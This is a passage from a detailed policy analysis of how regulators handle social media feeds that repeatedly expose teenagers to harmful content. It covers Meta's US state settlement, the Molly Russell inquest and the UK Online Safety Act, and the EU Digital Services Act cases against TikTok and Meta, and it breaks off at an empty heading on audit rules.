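*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, stresses that the changes will come within months. That speed is a serious advantage, since the verdict in Kaley's case is still on appeal. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, welcomed many of the protections but told Jackson it would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more of what Meta knew.

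Others thought the payment was too small. Florida's attorney general, who did not join the settlement, called it "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Jackson put the cost at about three months of Meta's profit. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that the payment does not change the company's reason for capturing young people's attention.

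Meta argues that its rivals must adopt the same rules because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The argument is sound for time limits, but it also suits Meta, which would otherwise lose users to competitors. In Hendrix's *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (2026), Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, called the deal a "Trojan horse" that steers regulation towards industry self-regulation. After an hour with the text, he said he saw no monitoring of internal data, but the auditor's access rights seem to contradict this. His objection that Meta accepted no general duty of care is more serious, because such a duty could cover harmful changes to the feed that nobody foresaw in 2026.

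Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, objects that the states used a lawsuit to obtain limits on speech that they could not have imposed by law. He cites the hiding of like counts, which resembles the California rule that the Ninth Circuit blocked. He also doubts that Meta consented freely, because it had warned that it could face liability of up to $1.4 trillion. But Meta, unlike the target of an informal threat, could defend itself in court and had begun to do so. Kosseff's argument about users is stronger, since they had no part in the negotiations and may have no way to challenge the result.

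In a review for AEI, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) describes the deal as a compromise that also leaves Meta well placed against its rivals, and calls it a "10-year experiment". Researchers may be able to treat it as one, since the terms apply only in the participating states. If Meta does not extend the limits to Florida, they could compare teenagers there with those in neighbouring Georgia, although the two states also differ in other ways.

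### Deadlines

The agreement took effect on 27 August 2026 and gave the states and Meta until about 26 October to choose an auditor. The pauses and the chronological option are due in late December, most other changes in late February 2027, and the age checks in August 2027. PPC Land expects the first public summary of an audit no earlier than the autumn of 2027. The time limits last five years unless Meta's rivals accept equivalent terms. Most other duties last ten years, but the auditor will produce only five annual reports, so no independent party is required to check the rule on sensitive topics in the later years.

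The states do not think the settlement went far enough. About two months after it, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass further protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

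## The Molly Russell inquest and the UK duty to count cumulative harm

Meta agreed in a settlement to break up repeated posts on sensitive topics. In the United Kingdom, Parliament made repetition part of the legal definition of harm in the Online Safety Act, which it passed in October 2023. A year earlier, an inquest had examined what social media showed Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, before she died in November 2017.

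### What the coroner found

The coroner, Andrew Walker, heard evidence for two weeks in September 2022. In the months before her death, Molly had saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, according to the campaign group Good Law Project. Of these, 2,100 (about 13%) were related to depression, self-harm or suicide. The figures don't show what share of her feed these subjects took up, because they leave out posts she saw but didn't save, share or like.

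In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, Walker wrote that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which Molly had not asked for. Some of this material romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged people from talking to those who might have helped. He also criticised the overall mix for normalising her condition "without any counterbalance of normality".

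Meta executive Elizabeth Lagone thought that posts which the family said encouraged suicide were safe, while Pinterest executive Judson Hoffman admitted that his site was "not safe" when Molly used it, according to STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'*.

Walker concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". RTÉ reported that he did not think it would be "safe" to record suicide. He found that the material had probably worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

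Coroners make such findings on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Walker did not have to find that Molly would have lived without the posts. The threshold resembles the one in Kaley's case, where a contribution had to be more than remote or trivial, but Kaley's jury also had to decide whether the companies had been negligent. An inquest establishes who died and how, when and where. English law forbids coroners from wording a conclusion so that it appears to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability.

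The inquest's finding was about causation. A court hearing a claim for damages would still have to decide whether any company had breached a duty to Molly. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* reports her family's statement that tech platforms had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child", which legally goes too far.

Walker sent his report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. He recommended that the government consider an independent regulator, new legislation, age checks, separate platforms for children and adults, and the use of algorithms to provide content. The recipients had 56 days to say what they would do or why they would do nothing, but they did not have to follow his advice. The official record, Walker's *Molly Russell* (2022), includes replies from all five.

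He also asked the government to consider whether platforms should retain the material a child has viewed. As Kaley's case showed, it can be impossible to reconstruct a feed years later. The Online Safety Act now lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information for a coroner about what a dead child encountered online, including the role algorithms played.

### Repetition as harm

Section 234 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines harm as physical or psychological harm, including cumulative harm that arises when someone repeatedly encounters one kind of content or encounters it in combination with another kind. Both cases expressly include content that reaches people through algorithms. For example, a feed could cause cumulative harm by repeatedly showing someone dieting videos, or by mixing those videos with clips mocking people's bodies.

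Section 234 also covers risks from functions, such as notifications and autoplay, that make harm more likely when used together. Ofcom can therefore consider their joint effect, whereas Meta wanted the court in Kaley's case to rule on each feature separately.

The section is only a definition, and the duties that use it depend on the kind of content. The Act distinguishes three groups of content harmful to children:

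- Primary priority content is pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.
- Priority content includes bullying, hatred and serious violence.
- Non-designated content is any other kind that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of UK children.

Ordinary dieting videos could only count as non-designated content. They might qualify even if each video is harmless on its own, because harm includes cumulative harm. Ofcom has identified two kinds of such content: content that stigmatises body types and content that promotes depression or hopelessness. But a company's duty to protect children from non-designated content covers only the kinds it has identified in its own risk assessment.

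Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* explains that this duty also applies only if the risk comes from the nature of the content "rather than the fact of its dissemination". A company could argue that mild dieting videos fall outside the duty because they harm children only through repetition. Ofcom could reply that their content matters too, since a feed full of woodworking videos would do no harm. Ofcom's reading would fit section 234 better, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

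### Risk assessments and significant changes

Every social media service that children are likely to use must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" children's risk assessment. The company has to consider how its algorithms affect children's exposure to each kind of harmful content, and how features such as autoplay affect how much children use the service. Ofcom expects companies to consult its *Children's Register of Risks*, which explains that harm can be cumulative. The assessment matters because the Act's general duty to reduce risks to children refers to the risks the company identifies in it.

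Companies must keep their assessments up to date, and Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) recommends a review at least once a year. They must also do a new assessment before making a significant change to the design or operation of a service. Ofcom's guidance treats a change as likely to be significant if, for example, it affects a large share of users or a vulnerable group such as children, or weakens existing safety measures. Ofcom has also given the launch of new AI tools as an example. The guidance sets no numerical threshold.

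On 6 October 2026, Ofcom opened its first investigation of Meta under the Act. It concerns Instants, a feature for sharing disappearing photos that Instagram launched in May. *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act* (Fox, 2026) reports that Ofcom is examining whether Meta adequately assessed the risks before the launch. Meta says that Instants has safeguards, such as blocking screenshots, and that it briefed Ofcom beforehand, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*.

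Instants has a launch date, so it is easy to check whether an assessment came before the launch. A ranking model that keeps learning rarely changes so visibly. Suppose a company's weekly updates each raise the share of depressing posts in some teenagers' feeds by a fiftieth of its current level. The share goes from 5% to 5.1% in the first week, which hardly anyone would call significant, but after a year it is 14%. An annual review could catch this if the company compared the worst-affected teenagers' feeds with those of a year earlier.

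Ofcom has tried to learn of changes earlier. In March 2026 it wrote to the companies behind six services popular with children, and in May it published their answers in *Tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). Meta, Roblox, Snap and YouTube promised to notify Ofcom whenever they finish assessing a significant change. TikTok said it would do so where required. These promises help only if the company recognises that a change is significant.

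Ofcom is also considering whether to order audits by independent experts and to monitor the companies' systems remotely as they run. These powers suit a learning feed better because Ofcom can use them even when a company reports no change, but it would have to check the feed more than once.

### What recommender systems must filter out

Ofcom's children's code has contained three measures for recommender systems since July 2025:

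| Content | What the company should do in a child's feed |
|---|---|
| Possible primary priority content | Leave it out |
| Possible priority content other than bullying, or non-designated content the company has identified | Leave it out or give it low prominence |
| Posts that a child has marked negatively | Leave out the post and make similar ones less likely |

The two filtering measures apply to services with a medium or high risk of the content concerned. The feedback measure applies only to large services with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of content. Companies must treat every UK user as a child unless a highly effective age check has shown the user is an adult.

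Companies have to act on content that is only potentially harmful, without waiting for a moderator's decision. This was one of the main changes from the draft codes, according to *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* (Figueiredo, 2025). Companies should use "relevant available information" to identify such content.

That information concerns each post, and none of the three measures requires a company to count how many similar posts a child has already seen. Cumulative exposure matters only indirectly, through the risk assessment that companies should consider when deciding how to treat priority and non-designated content. If moderators review a post and decide it is not harmful, the filtering measures no longer apply to it. A company could therefore show a child 40 gloomy posts in one evening if moderators had cleared each of them.

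"Low prominence" has no numerical limit either. If demotion cuts a kind of content to 2% of a child's feed of 400 videos a day, the child still gets eight such videos a day, or about 2,900 a year.

The feedback measure gives explicit feedback priority over engagement signals. If a boy rejects a violent video, the company must hide it from him and make similar ones less likely to appear, even if he watched it to the end. Other users must not be able to see his choice. But the code does not specify how large the reduction should be or how long it should last. The measure also does little for children who are drawn to the content that harms them. Molly saved, shared or liked the 2,100 posts, and a system would have counted each of those actions as approval.

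Companies can go further than the code. YouTube told Ofcom that it already has safeguards to reduce repeated recommendations of some content. Ofcom could ask every large service for the same safeguards.

### Little measured improvement

Ofcom surveyed children shortly before and after the duties took effect in July 2025. In November and December that year, 73% of those aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content within four weeks, about the same as in the spring. Just over a third of them had come across it while scrolling their feed (Ofcom, 2026). Among secondary-school children who saw harmful content, 53% recalled seeing it on TikTok and 36% on YouTube. Neither company offered significant changes to its feeds, and both said their feeds were already safe for children.

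The 73% is disappointing, but it is a poor measure of cumulative harm. It would be the same if every child in that group had gone from seeing 40 harmful posts a month to seeing four, or from four to 40. The second survey may also have come too early to show the duties' full effect, since it took place only four or five months after they began.

Ofcom must report on content harmful to children at least every three years. For the first of these reports, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), it asked for evidence on how often children encounter such content. William (2026) reported in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* that Ofcom had found the new measures had not "significantly" changed how many children suffer harm from social media.

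Ofcom has also examined more than a hundred risk assessments and found "unacceptable issues" with many of them. Snap changed several of its risk ratings after Ofcom intervened. In September 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a charity set up in Molly's memory, asked Ofcom to investigate Meta's assessment, arguing that a proper one would have captured risks that Meta was then rushing to address. Outsiders can't easily judge such complaints. In reply to an information request, Ofcom said that the law prevented it from releasing Meta's assessments and that it had not penalised Meta for failing to complete one.

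On 16 July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok uses adequate systems to protect children from harmful content, including its age checks. Ofcom stressed in *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) that it had not yet reached a conclusion. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. TikTok is confident that it complies, according to La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026). Unlike the Instants case, this investigation does not depend on a particular change.

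### Compliance while harm continues

A company that follows Ofcom's code counts as complying with the duties the code covers, even if children are still coming to harm. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation (2024) objected to this approach when Ofcom drafted its codes on illegal content. It wanted companies to keep adjusting their systems until they reached the goal, instead of adopting a list of tools.

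The protection gives companies certainty, and it would be unfair to fine a company for following official advice. But the code covers the duties to protect children and handle complaints, not the duty to assess risks. Ofcom could therefore still act against a company that adopts every measure in the code if its risk assessment broke the law by ignoring what repeated exposure does to children.

At a parliamentary hearing, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, answered the criticism that the regulator is slow by arguing that it needed codes before it could measure companies' responses or enforce the rules (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, transcript, 2026). He said the next phase would be about changing companies' behaviour, and he promised to share metrics on what children actually experience. He also wanted more resources, partly because of the government's planned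 social media ban for children.

Two people who helped to shape the Act think Ofcom could already do more with it. The Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) records a November hearing at which the former minister Sir Jeremy Wright said the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. He added that a lack of improvement may be partly due to new harms appearing as companies deal with old ones. Lorna Woods, a law professor, observed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as age checks and effective removal of content.

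Woods's explanation fits the recommender measures only in part. Section 234 specifically mentions repetition and algorithms, but in a definition, not as a measure companies must take. Ofcom could probably amend its code to limit repeated exposure without needing a new Act, though it would have to show that the limit was proportionate and protected freedom of expression.

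## The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

Unlike the UK's Online Safety Act, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not define cumulative harm. The European Commission has still used the DSA to challenge a feed for repeating videos that are lawful and within the platform's own rules. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced its provisional view that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor adequately reduced the risk of rabbit holes in its "For You" feed. A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that narrows to one kind of content as the user interacts with it.

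The Commission calls such announcements preliminary findings. They resemble criminal charges in that the company can see the evidence and answer it before the Commission decides. Only one of the main cases about the design of TikTok's and Meta's services has ended, and it ended without a finding that the company broke the law.

| Case | Subject | Stage in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, opened April 2024 | Rewards for watching videos | Closed in August 2024 after TikTok promised to withdraw the programme |
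| TikTok, February 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| Meta, July 2026 | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings |
| TikTok, November 2026 | Rabbit holes in the "For You" feed | Preliminary findings |

### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) imposes its heaviest duties on very large online platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. TikTok has about 170 million. Article 34 requires these platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services.

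In Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), the legal scholars Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt list four groups of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The risk from a feed that narrows to dieting videos falls mainly in the fourth group. Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so the Commission does not have to identify an injured user like Kaley.

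Companies must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Each time, they must examine whether and how their recommender systems influence those risks.

Article 35 then requires mitigation measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. A company may have to change its interface or its recommender system. Because the measures must be effective, a company that introduces a dozen safety tools can still break the law if the tools don't work. In the UK, by contrast, a company that follows Ofcom's code is treated as meeting the duties the code covers. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

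Three other articles concern feeds. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer an option that does not use profiling. Like the optional feeds in the American settlements, that option helps only people who choose it. Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors.

### TikTok Lite and the assessment before launch

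In April 2024 TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain, with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. The Commission opened a case within weeks. It suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without "prior diligent assessment of the risks", especially of addiction (law firm Slaughter and May, *TikTok's "addictive design" provisionally found to be a breach of the DSA*, 2026). TikTok soon suspended the rewards, and in August 2024 it made a binding commitment to withdraw them permanently from the EU.

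The rewards programme was easy to challenge because it had a launch date and openly paid people to watch more. It is much less clear whether retraining a ranking model counts as deploying a functionality. Users see no new feature on the screen, and a single update will rarely have a critical impact. If every update counted, a company that updated its model every 10 minutes would need 144 assessments a day.

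A deliberate change of goal, like YouTube's move from clicks to watch time, would more plausibly require a prior assessment. Gradual changes will usually have to be identified in the yearly assessment, so its quality is unusually important for a feed that keeps learning. All the 2026 cases in the table concern general duties that do not depend on a launch.

### Addictive design

The first case mostly targeted the interface. On 6 February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system made TikTok addictive. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), such features constantly reward users with new content, which puts the brain into "autopilot mode".

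The Commission objected that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could calculate both from its own logs. The Commission also considered the existing safeguards too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up parental controls. It suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*.

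On 10 July, the Commission told Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default on Facebook and Instagram, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*. Stanciuc put the maximum fine at about $12 billion. Meta's American settlement, less than seven weeks later, kept infinite scroll and left autoplay on by default. In July the Commission also issued preliminary findings about minors' TikTok accounts, mainly because strangers could see the minors' posts.

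The Commission can describe the danger of features such as autoplay without knowing what the model recommended to anyone, because those features do not change each time the model is retrained. But a feed with page breaks and no autoplay can still fill up with dieting videos, and the Commission would have to bring a case about ranking to address that.

### The November findings

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission describes the rabbit hole as a feedback loop in which the more users interact with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, TikTok's system uses this as a signal of interest and recommends more of them. Press-release extracts in Cunningham (2026), *EU charges TikTok over leading users into harmful 'rabbit holes'*, list anxiety,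 body dissatisfaction and the worsening of existing eating disorders among the possible effects.

Commission officials told journalists that investigators had deliberately focused on videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. One official called them the "least harmful" category. The officials' examples were "what I eat in a day" videos and SkinnyTok, a trend that promotes thinness (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). They argued that such videos may look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition, particularly to young and vulnerable people.

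Excluding prohibited videos made the case harder to prove, but it also means that TikTok cannot answer it by blaming imperfect moderation and promising to remove more, because the company has decided to allow every video at issue. The Commission also has more freedom than an American legislature to single out topics such as body image. Doing so in the United States would probably trigger strict scrutiny. EU law protects freedom of expression too, but the Commission is not asking TikTok to delete anything.

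Martin reports that the investigators had TikTok's internal documents and data. They also studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in the design of such systems. One official said they did not need the exact algorithm, which is plausible because the code alone would not reveal what a particular teenager sees. That also depends on her profile and on the learned parameters, which change constantly. Investigators can learn what the system rewards from internal documents and how the feed responds from tests.

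Still, 20,000 videos is not a large sample for studying slow change. Luo and colleagues reported 400 videos a day for a typical user in China, so the whole sample equals 50 days of one such person's feed. Outsiders do not know whether the Commission's videos came from a few accounts over several weeks or from many accounts over a few hours.

Short tests can detect one kind of narrowing. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes research by Amnesty International in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. TikTok has disputed the findings. A change that fast comes mostly from the user's profile. It would take much longer to find out whether retraining had made the feed worse for everyone, or whether the videos had changed what teenagers wanted to see.

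### Dispersion, refresh and "not interested"

TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is dispersion, its name for measures that break up runs of similar videos. Users can also refresh the feed, which restarts it with general recommendations, or press "not interested" on a video. Officials told Martin that dispersion is ineffective, that a refresh helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while.

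The Commission's press release is more cautious. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission says that TikTok's diversification measures "do not sufficiently reduce" repetition and that pressing "not interested" "may not be enough" to change the feed. Insufficiency is easier to prove than complete failure, and it may be all the Commission needs to prove, since Article 35 requires measures to be effective.

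The Commission's explanation for the weak button is that TikTok gives viewing time priority over users' requests to see less of something. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a press of "not interested" cuts the scores of dieting videos by 40%, and each dieting video that the user later watches to the end raises them by 5%. After 11 such videos, the scores are back above their original level:

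0.6 × 1.05¹¹ ≈ 1.03

Someone who is trying to stop watching dieting videos but still watches one occasionally would undo her own request within days. A refresh would wear off similarly, because the system relearns the interest from the same behaviour.

The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want. It suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Officials said the case was "addressing a business model" and that TikTok's settlement with Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommender system. They also called the case the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, although the February findings had already asked TikTok to adapt its recommender.

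Removing viewing time from the signals a feed uses would help people who watch passively, because lingering on a video through inattention would no longer count as wanting more like it. It would help less if likes, shares and saves kept their present weight, since those were the signals in Molly Russell's record. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out that people also like videos to draw attention to a subject, or save them to criticise later, without wanting more.

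Explicit feedback has limits too, since a girl with an eating disorder may well ask for dieting videos. A feed that depended on likes could also be worse for other users, because it might reward creators who beg for likes, much as feeds that relied on clicks once rewarded misleading titles. The Commission's remedy would probably make many rabbit holes less severe, but TikTok would still need to limit repetition for users who choose the harmful topic themselves.

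### TikTok's risk assessment for 2025

TikTok had already identified the danger, which it calls "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, in which TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if the videos follow its rules. TikTok can therefore hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Its dispute with the Commission is about how well it measured and reduced the risk.

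The ratings reveal little about that. TikTok places Concentrated Content in a wider category called Online Engagement Risks, together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It then gives the whole category a single set of ratings:

| What TikTok rated | Rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before mitigation | Medium-High |
| Risk after mitigation | Medium |

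A reader can't tell how much rabbit holes contribute to the final "Medium" rating, or whether the risk is the same for a 14-year-old as for an adult. If TikTok got better at removing dangerous challenges while its feed became more repetitive, the two changes could cancel out and leave the category's rating the same.

TikTok's account of the cause is also incomplete. It correctly attributes risks to adults partly to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", but leaves out how its recommender system influences that use. Article 34 requires the company to examine how the system contributes to the risks. Isola found only limited information about what the system shows people after a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

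The evidence for the final rating has a more basic flaw. TikTok bases the rating partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos it permits. If TikTok removed twice as many prohibited videos next year, a teenager whose feed includes 40 permitted dieting videos a day could still see all 40. Removal counts are hard to interpret even for prohibited content, because a rise may mean either better moderation or more harmful uploads.

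TikTok reports how many people used the tools that users operate themselves. These figures help in judging whether people can find a tool, but not whether it works. A million people could press "not interested" and still see much the same videos a week later.

TikTok's description of dispersion leaves out the most important number, which is how much repetition it allows. The company says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", so it could relax the limit without outsiders noticing. As with Meta's duty to break up sensitive posts, a limit only on consecutive videos could still leave much of the feed about dieting.

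TikTok may have better evidence than it published, since companies can leave sensitive data out of the public version. But the Commission has seen internal documents and still considers the assessment inadequate. The problem extends beyond TikTok's 2025 report. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compared Meta's and TikTok's EU assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits, and found significant gaps between how the companies described their measures and how well those measures worked.

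### What an adequate measure would record

Isola argues that a safeguard against rabbit holes should reduce how often, and for how long, people receive recommendations that become harmful when repeated. To measure this, TikTok would have to follow accounts over time and record what share of each feed covers sensitive topics. It would need separate results for minors and for the most exposed users, because an average across all users would hide their problems.

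TikTok would also need a comparison group. Suppose it divided 200,000 teenagers at random into two equal groups and used dispersion in only one of them for three months. These invented results show what the Commission could learn:

| Measure | Without dispersion | With dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the feed on sensitive topics | 6% | 5.5% |
| Teenagers above 30% for at least four weeks | 2,000 | 1,400 |
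| Typical time above 30% among those teenagers | 9 weeks | 6 weeks |

In this example, dispersion reduces the number of heavily exposed teenagers by 30% and shortens their exposure by a third. It still leaves 1,400 in every 100,000 teenagers with weeks of concentrated exposure, or 140,000 in 10 million. The Commission and TikTok could then argue about whether that is acceptable. Removal counts would not help answer that question, because a video that moderators delete disappears for both groups.

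TikTok would have to repeat the measurement after important changes to the model and record which versions were in use. It should also measure how long the effect of "not interested" lasts. None of these figures would establish that the videos made anyone ill. To establish that, researchers would have to ask teenagers in both groups about their mood, sleep and eating, preferably before the trial as well as after.

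TikTok has the technical means to run such a trial. Martin reports that the company has withheld safeguards against repeated exposure from about a tenth of its users. Withholding a safeguard from teenagers who may need it raises an ethical problem, but a company can reduce this problem by testing two versions of the safeguard against each other or by stopping the trial as soon as one group does worse.

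### How clear does the law have to be?

Slaughter and May objected in March that the Commission is making law through enforcement and that companies cannot know when high engagement becomes illegal addiction. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention addictive design, and the recitals that do mention it are not binding. The firm also cited a 2024 review in which the Commission found no specific EU provisions on addictive design and warned of "legal uncertainty".

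The objection has some force. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, could have clarified the standard in its first report on systemic risks, but it stressed that the report was not guidance. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the report as largely a "descriptive compilation". The Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors are more concrete and recommend, for example, that platforms turn off autoplay by default, but they explain Article 28 rather than Articles 34 and 35.

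Critics of TikTok also complain that the DSA is vague. Dittmer, who writes about Amnesty's research on the platform, argues that the DSA leaves regulators to prove non-compliance without first setting clear enough standards. She wants binding design rules and would make companies prove that they comply. Slaughter and May would prefer lawmakers to settle such questions in the planned Digital Fairness Act before the Commission orders a redesign.

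A duty to assess risks has to be fairly general, however, because lawmakers cannot list every way a service might cause harm. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) argues that the Commission's scrutiny of design "falls squarely" within the systemic risk framework. The complaint about uncertainty is also weaker in the November case than in the February one. TikTok had named the risk, described how it arises and built a safeguard against it, so it did not need the Commission to explain what to measure. It still has good reason to ask how much repetition is too much, because neither the Commission's public statements nor TikTok's report gives a number.

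Slaughter and May describes the two articles as relying on "self-incrimination", because companies must report their own dangers to the authority that can fine them. This tempts companies to write bland assessments. But an inadequate assessment is itself a breach of the DSA, whereas American negligence law gives companies some reason to avoid research on harm altogether. The Commission noted that TikTok's assessments had identified some of the problems but had not analysed them properly.

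### Proof of harm and secret tests

Slaughter and May also asked whether the Commission would show that TikTok's features cause harm rather than correlate with it. The firm was writing about the February case, but the question also applies to rabbit holes. Neither a sample of videos nor the judgement of psychologists can show how many people became ill because of a feed. In its press release, the Commission claims only that repeated exposure "may have serious negative effects".

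How much proof the Commission needs depends on the alleged breach. To show that TikTok's assessment was inadequate, it needs to prove only that a risk was foreseeable and that TikTok analysed it poorly, and TikTok's report supplies much of the evidence. To show that the safeguards were ineffective, it needs evidence that repetition continued despite them. Evidence of actual harm matters most for proportionality. A court reviewing an order to drop viewing time will want to know how much illness the change could prevent, and whether a stricter form of dispersion would achieve the same with less disruption.

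Slaughter and May fears that a forced redesign could destroy much of TikTok's value to creators and advertisers and could favour rivals that keep the same features. Martin reports that the Commission is "looking more widely beyond TikTok", and rivals would benefit less if further cases followed soon. The Commission has been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024, but had published no findings on them when it announced its findings against TikTok.

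In response to the November findings, TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). TikTok also said that they "distort our platform's architecture" and that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). If the Commission has overestimated the weight of viewing time, TikTok could correct the estimate by showing it the actual weights or the results of an experiment on the "not interested" button.

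Checking the Commission's own tests is harder. Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools and had to keep specific methods secret so that platforms could not game them. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A platform that knew how test accounts behaved could similarly give those accounts an unusually varied feed.

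But secrecy about the tests prevents independent researchers from finding errors, such as test accounts that watch dieting videos far more persistently than any real teenager would. It also prevents other companies from running the same tests on their own feeds. TikTok can examine the Commission's file, but the public cannot. Emissions limits are public even when inspectors do not announce which cars they will test. The Commission could similarly reduce the problem by publishing its measures, its definition of a rabbit hole and the range of behaviour it simulated, while keeping the accounts' identities and schedules secret.

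### From preliminary findings to a decision

TikTok can reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its view, it can adopt a non-compliance decision, which TikTok could challenge in the EU courts. TikTok had not yet given its formal response when Dittmer wrote on 16 November.

The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reported that a fine could come in 2027. The case against X, the only precedent Slaughter and May cites, suggests a longer wait, since the decision came 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, the Commission would decide on addictive design in July 2027 and on rabbit holes in April 2028. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie estimates the maximum fine at about €10 billion, but the figure is uncertain because neither TikTok nor ByteDance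 publishes its global revenue.

A decision in April 2028 would come more than four years after the Commission opened its main investigation of TikTok in February 2024. By then, many of today's 14-year-old users would have turned 15 or 16, and TikTok would have replaced its models many times. The Commission's case can still apply after those updates because it concerns lasting choices, such as the use of viewing time, rather than a particular model. TikTok could still argue that its safeguards have improved since the tests, and the Commission would need new tests to respond.

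The DSA also lets the Commission impose interim measures during an investigation if users are at risk of serious damage. The Commission threatened to use them against TikTok Lite in 2024, and TikTok suspended the app's rewards programme two days later. Suspending a new programme is much simpler than changing the ranking of an established feed for 170 million people on provisional evidence. A narrower order might be easier to defend, such as one requiring TikTok to make "not interested" last until the user reverses it.

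## Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Commission may need until 2028 to decide the rabbit-hole case, but Article 37 of the DSA also requires every very large online platform to have an independent organisation audit its compliance each year. The audit covers the duties on recommender systems and systemic risks, among others. Yearly audits could suit a feed that keeps changing, because a returning auditor can compare it with its earlier state. In the first two rounds, however, auditors mostly checked settings, documents and procedures.

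### What the rules require

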